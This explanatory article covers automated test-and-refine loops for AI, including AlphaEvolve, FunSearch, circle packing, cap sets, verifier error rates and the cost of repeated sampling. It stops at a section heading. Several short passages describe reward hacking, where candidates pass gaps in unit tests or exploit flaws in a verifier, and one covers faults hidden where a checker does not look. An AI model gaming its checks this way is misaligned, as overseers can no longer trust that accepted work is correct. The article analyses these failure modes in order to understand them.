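# Iterative test-and-refine loops: how fast automatic checking speeds up AI improvement, and where it fails

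## How a test-and-refine loop works

In a test-and-refine loop, a computer system proposes solutions to a problem, tests each one automatically, keeps the better ones and uses them to produce new ones. Today a large language model usually proposes the solutions. Researchers run such loops to find mathematical constructions, speed up software and train language models. Much of the interest in them comes from the claim that AI systems should improve fast where a machine can check answers reliably and with little computation, because no round of the loop has to wait for a person's judgment or a laboratory result. How far this claim holds depends a good deal on how the loop is built, and most of all on its test.

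Every test-and-refine loop has four parts. The *generator* proposes *candidates*, which can be answers, programs, proofs or designs. The *verifier* automatically accepts, rejects or scores each candidate (papers also call it an evaluator, a checker or a fitness function). A *selection rule* picks the candidates that the loop builds on. A *memory* stores earlier candidates with their scores, so the generator can work from them as well as from the original problem.

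### An example: 26 circles in a square

A standard exercise for these systems is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It became standard after Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635 with a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs. By August 2026 the record in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* had reached 2.635983, which the table does not mark as proven optimal.

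A candidate here is a short program. Running it gives 26 centres $(x_i, y_i)$ and 26 radii $r_i$, which makes 78 numbers, and the verifier needs nothing else. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, writes out the conditions. All radii must be positive, every circle must lie inside the square,

$$r_i \le x_i \le 1 - r_i, \qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1 - r_i,$$

and for each of the 325 pairs the centres must be at least as far apart as the two radii together:

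$$r_i + r_j \le \sqrt{(x_j - x_i)^2 + (y_j - y_i)^2}.$$

If everything holds, the score is the sum of the radii. If one inequality fails, the verifier rejects the candidate.

A reasonable starting program places 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fits a smaller one into a gap between four of them. The centre of the gap is 0.1414 from the centres of those four circles, so the small circle can have a radius of 0.0414, and the score is 2.5414.

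Even this verifier takes care to write. Python computes 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.19999999999999998, so a checker with no tolerance finds an overlap between neighbours in the grid and rejects a valid packing, which is a false negative. A checker that allows overlaps of up to a millionth produces false positives, because every radius can grow by half a millionth. For 26 circles, this adds 0.000013 to the sum, more than twice the gap between the last two records. Sander keeps the tolerance at zero and has the checker shrink the packing slightly to remove rounding artefacts. The checker also recomputes the sum itself and shares no code with the candidate program.

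### One cycle, and the next

Each round begins when the controlling software takes a program from memory (here, the grid) and prompts the model with the program's code, its score, and a description of the task. The model writes a changed version, the computer runs it, and the verifier checks the output.

Suppose the model's first idea is to enlarge the small circle to a radius of 0.05. The new program returns radii that add up to 2.55, more than the grid's total. But the small circle's centre is only 0.1414 from its neighbours' centres, and the circles need 0.15 to avoid overlapping, so the verifier rejects the program and the grid remains the current best. The failed attempt can still help, because the next prompt in Sander's loop contains the last 12 ideas with their outcomes. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that can also add written feedback from the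 test. The model then has the grid code and a record that this change failed.

Suppose the second idea is to adjust the centres with a numerical optimiser, and this gives a valid packing with a sum of 2.60. The verifier accepts it and the program goes into memory. Later prompts show the optimiser instead of the grid, so the model has a better program to rewrite. The score to beat is also higher, so a packing with a sum of 2.58 no longer counts as an improvement, though it would have one round earlier.

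Unlike the grid program, the optimiser program also contains no packing and has to search for one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, mostly ran AlphaEvolve this way, giving each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scoring it by the best construction it found. One slow, compute-intensive call to the language model then produces a program that can search through perhaps millions of constructions using little compute.

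The formulation of the task also determines the search space, the set of candidates the loop can reach. In a variant of the circle problem in *ExpEvolve* (2026), the program returns only the centres, and linear programming (a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints) finds the best radii. This prevents the oversized circle seen in the first round. For the grid, the linear program gives the same 2.5414, so only moving the centres can improve the result.

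In a run logged by Sander, the loop worked on 12 numbers of circles at once, with one language model on a home computer. Of the 14 rounds after the starting program, eight produced a new best program, five ended in rejection and one produced no code. The first five rounds raised the total score by 0.57 for about $5, while the other nine added 0.02 for about $23. The run also set ten records, but these are weak evidence that the loop is powerful, because the starting program had already beaten all ten old values before the model revised it. The old value for 101 circles was even lower than Packomania's figure for 100, although adding a tiny circle to that packing of 100 would have given a higher value.

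That run kept only the best program so far and replaced it when another scored higher. This rule can get stuck. In the grid, every circle sits tight against its neighbours, and the first rough version of a better layout may well score lower. Larger systems therefore keep a population of programs and sometimes build on one that is not the best. One rule that Lange and colleagues use ranks the stored programs from best to worst and picks the program of rank $k$ with a probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, every program has the same chance. With $\alpha = 1$ and three stored programs, the chances are about 55%, 27% and 18%, and for very large $\alpha$ the rule almost always picks the best program. They also divide the population into "islands" that develop separately and only occasionally exchange programs, so that one early success does not take over the whole run.

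Most of what a loop generates does not contribute to its final result. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each. On the mathematical problems, the median chain from the starting program to the final best one was only six steps long, and most of the remaining rounds went into branches that did not lead to the best program. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run, so these systems have an incomplete memory of earlier attempts.

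### From blind mutation to informed rewriting

The population, the islands and much of the vocabulary come from evolutionary computation. Genetic algorithms keep a pool of candidate solutions, change them at random (mutation), combine parts of two parents (crossover) and let the higher-scoring ones produce the next generation. Genetic programming does the same with computer programs, but its mutations ignore what a program is for and usually break working code. Researchers could write better mutation rules by hand, but Novikov and colleagues note that such rules are hard to design and can miss what matters in a given field. A language model replaces these rules with edits informed by the code, the task and what it has learned about mathematics and programming, which Georgiev and colleagues contrast with "random character flips". FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, used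 this approach on single short functions, and AlphaEvolve uses it on whole files. Still, the most common kind of edit that Pelleriti and colleagues found was a change to numerical settings, which random mutation could also have made.

### What different verifiers guarantee

People have to write the verifiers, which vary enormously both in the effort they take and in how reliable their acceptance of a solution is. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a mathematical problem in a few hours or less. The subject experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), who also used AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

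A **proof checker** gives the strongest guarantee. Lean, for example, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Georgiev and colleagues describe a case in which AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct and a third wrote the proof out in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in Lean. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

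The circle checker is a **numerical scorer**. It shows, within rounding error, whether a packing is valid and what its radii add up to, but not how far that sum is from the maximum.

**Unit tests** run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with correct ones. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite low-level code for attention, the central calculation in today's language models, and checked each new version against the original code on random inputs. Passing shows only that the code works on those inputs, so human experts had to confirm the final version for all possible inputs. Gaps in the tests allow reward hacking, in which a candidate scores well without doing what the test's designer intended.

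With a **timed benchmark**, the score is speed. For a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's language model, the same team timed candidates on Google's own AI chips. The loop used half of the input sizes the team had collected, and the other half were held out from selection for a final test. A speed result holds for the hardware and mix of inputs tested, and it does not show that the program is correct. Correctness was safe to assume here only because candidates could change how the routine divides up its work but not what it computes.

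A **simulator** stands in for a system that is too expensive or too risky to experiment on. Novikov and colleagues used records of past workloads to simulate Google's data centres and score rules for assigning jobs to machines. A good score shows only that a rule works in the simulation, so Google had to deploy the new rule to find out whether it worked in practice. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulation, and the rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

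An **answer key** holds the correct final answers to a set of questions, such as the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A match guarantees that the final answer is right, but the reasoning may still be wrong or the answer a lucky guess. A loop that picks the top scorer out of many candidates favors lucky ones. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) retested programs that a loop had selected using three passes through the AIME questions, and found that their accuracy was lower over ten passes.

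Finally, a **model acting as judge** can score qualities that are hard to express as a formula. AlphaEvolve can use one to grade how simple a program is, and *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) uses a model to compare pairs of candidates even in circle packing. Acceptance guarantees only that this model, given this prompt, preferred the candidate, so the judge's reliability has to be measured against human judgments. When Pelleriti and colleagues used a judge to label 200 code edits by type, its labels exactly matched a human's for 74.5% of them. That level of agreement is decent for statistics over thousands of edits but rather poor for deciding on any single edit.

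### Where the improvement ends up

Suppose the circle run finishes with a packing that scores 2.6359. The gain is stored in an artefact, the program and the 78 numbers it returns, while the language model is unchanged. A model's output depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and on its prompt, and the search changes only the prompt, by filling it with good earlier candidates. On an unrelated problem, with none of that material in the prompt, the same model will do no better than before the run. A good packing program might also handle 27 circles, but it will not help with an unrelated task such as designing a bridge.

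Training stores the gain in the model's weights. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's results to make small changes to the weights, so that accepted outputs become more likely. These changes remain in place for every later prompt, including prompts about problems not used in training. This is why only training can make the model itself better at new problems, though it doesn't always do so.

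Search can still improve an AI system when the artefact is a part of that system. The clearest case is the matrix-multiplication routine. AlphaEvolve's version ran 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Search has also been applied to scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine the answers. Lange and colleagues evolved one that makes seven calls per question. It beat their hand-designed scaffolds on AIME problems and helped when they swapped in other models. The evidence for scaffolds is weaker, though, because in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues every automatically designed scaffold did worse on the test questions than a plain majority vote among repeated answers.

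Developers can also train the next model on what a search has found, which moves the gain from the artefacts into the model's weights. Novikov and colleagues called this a natural next step for AlphaEvolve. In 2025 they described the gains to their own system as moderate and said that each turn of this larger loop took on the order of months.

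## What theory says about speed, cost and the need for a reliable verifier

### Verifier's law

A test-and-refine loop can go no faster than its test. Jason Wei (2025) argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He calls this rule "verifier's law".

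Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable, and circle packing has all of them. People agree on what a good solution is (objective truth). Checking one candidate takes a few seconds (fast), and many candidates can be checked at the same time (scalable). The result of the check closely tracks the candidate's real quality (low noise). The check also ranks candidates by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them (continuous reward).

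The law is a conjecture based on experience, not a theorem. Neither ease of training nor verifiability has a unit, so the claim that they are proportional is loose. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so any failure can be explained by calling the task impossible. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because few popular benchmarks lack those properties and could serve as a comparison. His explanation is also informal. He says that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps with a lot of information in each. He does make one testable prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

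The law relies on some tasks being easier to check than to solve, as a sudoku is. Wei also lists tasks without this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports measurements for questions that an AI system answers by searching through many sources. Most of these took fewer tool calls to check than to solve, and the gap grew with difficulty.

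### When checking is harder than solving

Critics within AI safety object that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. The intuition that it is comes largely from a class of problems called NP, defined roughly as those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops after one step, but no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

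The reply is that the checker doesn't have to work for every possible program. A client who orders a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, and an honest programmer can easily supply a clearer one. Similarly, numbers with exactly two prime factors are easy to make by multiplying two large primes, but very hard to recognise from the product alone. If the generator also outputs the two primes, the check is quick.

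This works as long as nothing pushes the candidates towards faults the verifier can't detect. A programmer who wants to hide a fault needs only one place the client won't check, so the client has to check everywhere. People disagree about how much this matters. Those who think checking is easy point out that once someone has found a fault, others can usually confirm it quickly, so a second AI system could hunt for faults on the client's behalf. Critics answer that confirming individual faults never establishes that none is left. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post about the views of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, traces a huge difference in worldview to the question of whether checking is generally easy, because if it is, delegating work is generally viable.

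A test-and-refine loop can exploit flaws in its verifier without any intent to do so, because it keeps whatever scores well, for whatever reason. If one candidate in a thousand passes only because of a flaw, a run of many thousands will probably produce such candidates and build on them.

### Independent tries

The simplest loop has no memory and draws candidates from the same prompt until the verifier accepts one. Let $p$ be the chance that a single candidate is correct, and suppose for now that the verifier makes no errors. All of $k$ independent candidates fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

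$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ = 1%, a hundred tries succeed 63% of the time, and three hundred succeed 95% of the time.

The expected cost takes one more step. After the first try, the loop has either finished or, with probability $1-p$, is back where it began. The expected number of tries $N$ therefore satisfies $N = 1 + (1-p)N$, which gives $N = 1/p$. If each candidate costs $c_g$ to generate and $c_v$ to check, the expected cost of one success is

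$$\frac{c_g + c_v}{p}.$$

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to compare language models in dollars per correct answer, counting the cost of running the model. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, adds the cost of checking. It assumes that a person paid $50 an hour looks at each image for 20 seconds, which comes to 28 cents per candidate. If an image costs 4 cents to generate, free generation would lower the cost of a usable image by an eighth, while a free automatic check of the same quality would lower it by seven eighths. With an expensive coding agent and a cheap set of unit tests, generation accounts for most of the cost, so a cheaper check saves almost nothing.

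### The formula against data

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran this memoryless loop with up to 10,000 independent candidates per problem. They counted a problem as solved if any candidate was correct (pass@k, which they call coverage). The problems came from five collections: math word problems (GSM8K and MATH), formal statements to prove in Lean (miniF2F), programming contests (CodeContests), and real bug reports and feature requests from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). They stopped at 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite because attempts there are expensive.

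The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also cost less. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model at the time, solved 26.7% for $51. These models and scores are now out of date. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) left miniF2F out of its tests because modern models essentially saturate it.

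Some of the tests were faulty. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same candidate could pass on one run and fail on the next, though the results looked similar without those problems. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

We can check the formula against the figures. If every problem in a collection had the same $p$, equal to the average success rate of a single try, the formula would give the shares in the fourth column below.

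| Model and task | Solved with one try | Tries | Formula, if all problems were equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 5 | 58% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 57% |

The formula fails badly here because it assumes that all problems are equally difficult. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed Brown's data for 128 MATH problems and found that success on each individual problem did grow as the formula requires, as expected, since the attempts were independent by design. The average across problems doesn't follow the formula because the easy problems are solved early and the hard ones remain. For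 example, if $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ tries is $1/(k+1)$. Ten tries then leave 9% unsolved, compared with only 0.1% if $p$ is 50% for every problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove a general version. For large $k$, the unsolved share falls like $k^{-b}$ when the density of problems with success rates $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$, and under mild assumptions only then. How fast repeated sampling reduces the unsolved share therefore depends on how many problems in the collection the model almost never solves. More attempts don't help when $p$ is zero. None of the Pythia models, for example, solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 tries.

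Retries also raise the cost per solved task when tasks differ in difficulty. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, shows that if all tasks are equally hard, this cost equals the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate $p$, whatever the limit on retries. If difficulty varies, the cost rises as more retries are allowed, because retries go mostly to the harder tasks. For example, if half the tasks have a success rate of 90% and the other half 10%, nine out of ten tasks that fail the first time are hard ones. Huang then replayed recorded runs of a coding agent, OpenHands with GPT-5, on 500 software tasks. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of solved tasks from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per solved task from $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional task solved by the fourth attempt cost about $10.

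Someone with many problems and a fixed budget of tries can lessen this by choosing how to divide the tries among them. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two policies. The first works on each problem until it is solved, which can use up the whole budget on one hopeless problem. For the difficulty distributions common with language models, the number of problems it solves grows more slowly than the budget, for instance only doubling when the budget quadruples. The second policy gives every unsolved problem one try in turn, which avoids this because each failure is a sign that a problem is hard. Meir and colleagues prove that the second policy is the best way to distribute independent tries when nobody knows the difficulties in advance.

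### Keeping partial progress

When tries are independent, the loop discards whatever a failed candidate got right. Suppose a solution needs five separate steps, and the generator has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. If all five must be right in the same candidate, the chance of success is $(1/100)^5$ per try, so the loop needs about $10^{10}$ tries. If the verifier recognises each correct step and the loop keeps it, each step takes about 100 tries, and the whole solution takes about 500. In general, a solution with $n$ steps, each with probability $q$, takes $1/q^n$ tries if all the steps must be right at once and $n/q$ if the loop can find and keep them one at a time.

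The second figure rests on the strong assumptions that the chance of finding each step doesn't depend on the others, that a correct step stays correct when later ones are added, and that the score rises with every correct step. The last assumption fails for a combination lock with five dials of 100 positions each. The lock stays shut until all five dials are right, so a failed try doesn't show whether any single dial is correct, and the loop again needs $10^{10}$ tries. Most real tasks probably fall between these two cases. If three of the five steps each raise the score but the last two raise it only together, the first three take 300 tries and the last two take 10,000, so nearly all the tries are spent on the widest gap between visible improvements.

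A deceptive landscape is worse than a flat one because a necessary step lowers the score, so a loop that keeps only improvements discards that step every time it finds it. The tightly packed circle grid is an example. Keeping a population here means the loop uses part of its budget on candidates that really are worse.

A better generator helps both searches, but it helps the all-at-once search far more. If the chance of success per step rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the stepwise search needs 10 times fewer attempts and the all-at-once search 100,000 times fewer. So the quality of the language model matters most where the verifier gives the least guidance. A verifier with a finely graded score can make up for a weak generator, which is a good reason to include continuous reward on Wei's list. Wei adds that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. That works for a program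 that has to answer a thousand questions, but not for a single proof.

Theorem proving provides some evidence that keeping progress helps. In h1, the system of Moalla and colleagues, a language model edits one proof file in Lean. After each edit, Lean reports errors and lists what remains to prove. When the final check rejects a submission, a model summarizes the verified progress and the lessons from failed attempts, and work continues from the current file. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, extending one such attempt could cost less per success than starting h1 afresh several times. Fresh starts also helped where a single run of h1 scored below systems with a hand-designed workflow. Rerunning the unsolved problems from scratch closed most of those gaps, though often at a higher cost than extending a run. The Erdős result comes from one team testing its own system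 on a handful of problems. Lean also falls short of the ideal verifier in the five-step example, because it can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not whether the final proof will need it.

### What speed buys

If a check takes 10 seconds, 100 machines can do 864,000 checks in a day, or 8,640 each. Five machines can do only 260 in a year if each check takes a week, as a laboratory experiment might.

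The time each check takes matters as well as the number of checks, because each round of refinement builds on the result of the last. More machines can test more candidates per round, but they can't make the round shorter. If a candidate has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the next of the five steps right, and the verifier recognises each step, a hundred machines with ten-second checks have a 63% chance of finding the next step in a given round. They need about eight rounds for all five steps, or 80 seconds. Five machines with week-long checks have a 4.9% chance per round and need about 102 rounds, or close to two years. With 500 machines, nearly every week-long round finds a step, and the search takes five weeks. Adding more machines can't reduce this further unless one candidate gets several steps right at once. Wei is therefore right to list speed and scalability as separate properties.

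Fast checking also requires a large supply of candidates, which cost money to generate. Generating 864,000 candidates a day would cost about $6,200 at the $0.0072 per attempt that Brown and colleagues paid for the DeepSeek model, and about $147,000 at the $0.17 they paid for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When checking is this fast, generation becomes the bottleneck. This is a reason to have the language model write search programs that produce their own candidates, as AlphaEvolve often does. Work that the verifier does not shorten, such as setting up the task or deploying the result, further limits the overall gain.

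### What an acceptance is worth

The calculations so far assume an error-free verifier. Without a good one, much of the benefit of repeated sampling disappears. On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 candidates per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. When they selected an answer without the answer key, by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

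For a verifier that accepts and rejects, two error rates matter. Let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts, and $\beta$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct ones that it rejects. Out of all candidates, a share $p(1-\beta)$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)\alpha$ is incorrect and accepted. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

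$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 1% and no false negatives. With $p$ = 1%, 10,000 candidates contain 100 correct ones, and the verifier accepts all of them along with 99 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, so about 50% of what it accepts is correct. With $p$ = 0.1%, it accepts 10 correct candidates and about 100 incorrect ones, and the correct share falls to 9%. Drawing ten times as many candidates doesn't change these shares, because it multiplies both groups by ten.

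| Chance that a candidate is correct | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The share of accepted candidates that are correct depends on the ratio of $p$ to $\alpha$. For that share to reach 99%, false positives must be about a hundred times rarer than correct candidates. The hardest problems, where people would most like to use a long search, therefore need the best verifier, because correct candidates are rarest there.

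Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, draw the consequence for weak models. Even with an unlimited budget, a model that resamples until it passes the tests can be no more accurate than the share of its passing candidates that are correct. If a stronger model is right more often than that on its first try, the weaker one never catches up. (How often real tests let wrong programs through is a matter for experiments.)

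Over a mixed set of problems, more sampling can even lower the share of accepted programs that are correct. The easy problems are done after a few tries, and the remaining ones have a smaller $p$, so programs accepted for them are less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues observed this and also estimated how it limits the useful number of tries. If a correct program brings a benefit of 1 and a wrong one that passes causes a loss of $C$, accepting programs is worthwhile only when the share of correct ones is above $C/(1+C)$, which is 80% for $C$ = 4. With $C$ = 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even assuming free computing.

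False negatives usually do less harm. They raise the expected number of tries from $1/p$ to $1/(p(1-\beta))$, so a verifier that rejects half of the correct candidates doubles that number. If it has no false positives, everything it accepts is still correct. More tries don't help, however, if the verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice, but Brown and colleagues had found a case. One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer key, and it was the only problem in their sample for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced an answer marked correct in 10,000 tries.

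Verifier errors also undermine the advantage of keeping partial progress. If each attempt at a step has a 1 in 100 chance of being correct and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts, about half of the accepted steps are wrong, and the chance that all five are right is about 3%. A second verifier with the same error rate would raise the share of correct steps to about 99% if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Rerunning the same unit tests would not help, because they would miss the same errors again.

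### The best of many noisy scores

When a verifier gives graded scores, choosing the top candidate favors those whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and the verifier scores each with a normally distributed random error averaging zero. The loop keeps the candidate with the largest positive error, which overstates its quality by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The figure is 1.5 for 10 candidates and 4.9 for a million. Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when every individual score is unbiased.

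The effect can be large on small tests. If a program has a 50% chance of getting each of 30 questions right, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The best of 1,000 such programs will score around 80%, but it will score around 50% on a new set of questions. In a loop, the lucky score also becomes the score to beat, so the loop may reject candidates that are better.

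Selection still helps when the candidates differ in true quality. Suppose true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 scores then lies about 4.6 above the average, and on average half of that is real. Ten times as many measurements would allow either 10,000 candidates measured once each or 1,000 candidates measured ten times each and averaged. The first option raises the real gain from 2.3 to 2.7, and the second raises it to 3.1. When noise is this strong, repeating measurements helps more than adding candidates. Measuring every candidate once and retesting only the leaders takes fewer measurements than retesting them all.

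A new measurement of the winner, one that played no part in choosing it, removes the bias from the estimate. Held-out tests serve this purpose, but only as long as the loop doesn't select by their results. The new test must also differ from the old one wherever the old one was wrong. For example, a circle checker with too loose a tolerance will return the same inflated sum every time it runs.

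## Discovery runs in mathematics and algorithm design

Many open problems in mathematics, like circle packing, ask for an object that is as large or dense as possible under fixed rules. False positives are rare when a short program can check whether an object follows those rules, and an object that beats the published record is a new result however the loop found it. Google DeepMind has published results from evolutionary program search on such problems since 2023.

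### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presented FunSearch. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. For $n = 2$ there are nine lists, and the largest cap set has four of them. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to $n = 6$, where it is 112. For $n = 8$ there are 6,561 lists and far too many collections to try them all.

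FunSearch searched for a function that assigns each list a priority, rather than searching for the collection directly. The researchers wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, which starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the priority function. Its starting version gave every list the same priority.

One round went as follows.

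1. The software picked one of ten islands at random and drew two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It put both priority functions into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, and added the name of a third function without any code.
3. Codey, a fast code-writing model from Google, wrote the missing code. Seeing two versions in rising order of quality helps a model to continue the pattern.
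4. An evaluator ran the skeleton with the new function. If the program took longer than 30 seconds or returned an invalid set, the software discarded it. Otherwise it stored the program on the same island with its score.

FunSearch never put programs from different islands in the same prompt. Every four hours it wiped the five islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This moved computing time from stuck islands to more promising ones. Within an island, FunSearch grouped programs by their scores and drew a group with score $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$. The parameter $T$ fell as the island filled up, which made high-scoring groups more likely to be chosen, and then returned to its starting value.

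In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. For any two lists, exactly one third list completes a line, so to check the set, a computer only has to go through its 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is never in the set.

Finding the set was much harder, and only four of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, ten runs have a 25% chance of finding it, and about 100 runs have a 95% chance. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they sampled on the order of a million programs for their results.

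The team also studied how fast the largest cap sets grow with $n$, which mathematicians measure by the $n$-th root of their size. The new set gives $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$, less than the 2.2180 that other constructions had already reached. So the researchers had FunSearch look for "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, and this raised the lower bound to 2.2184. They then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, with the positions in each group interchangeable. Restricting the search to sets with this symmetry raised the bound to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain therefore came after people had read the code and narrowed the search. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true growth rate could still be far higher.

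FunSearch also produced an algorithm for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight, which avoids small gaps that no later item will fill. On held-out test problems with 5,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.68% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 3.98% more. All ten runs beat the standard rules. However, this advantage has not been proven mathematically, and it depends on the mix of items. On a different set of benchmark problems with 120 items each, FunSearch used 5.30% more bins than the minimum and best fit used 5.81% more.

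### AlphaEvolve's algorithm

FunSearch rewrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed a test that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of model outputs. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language and run tests that last for hours. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of model outputs.

The user supplies a scoring function and a complete starting program, which can be very crude. Comments mark the start and end of each block the loop may rewrite. Everything else stays fixed, including the scoring function, so the model can't raise its score by editing it.

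In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with several other earlier programs as inspiration. It lists these with their scores in a prompt requesting an improvement to the parent. Users can add equations, advice or whole research papers to the prompt. AlphaEvolve can also vary the prompt's wording at random, and a language model can suggest better instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

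The model usually returns a *diff*, a list of edits to the current code. Each edit contains an exact passage of that code and its replacement, so the model can make small changes to a long file without rewriting the rest. For short programs, it can return the whole code instead. The 2025 system used both Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was faster and produced many candidates, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced better ones.

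Testing happens in stages of increasing difficulty, and a candidate moves on only if it did well enough in every earlier stage. If a one-minute test removes 90% of candidates before a test that takes 100 minutes, the average testing time per candidate drops from 100 minutes to 11. The early tests also reject some good candidates, since an idea that works only on large cases never reaches them.

The database combines islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps good programs of different types. In outline, the algorithm is:

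```
database = {starting program, with its scores}

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, inspirations = database.sample()
    prompt = build_prompt(task, parent, inspirations)
    model  = pick(fast_model, strong_model)
    diff   = model.generate(prompt)
    child  = apply_diff(parent, diff)    # marked blocks only

    for test in tests_from_easy_to_hard:
        results = run(test, child)
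        if results are poor: stop testing this child

    if child passed every stage:
        database.add(child, results)

return the best program in the database
```

Many of these rounds run at the same time, so a slow test delays only its own candidate. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to test one candidate, and they advise splitting such a test across many machines to keep each round short.

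### Records in mathematics

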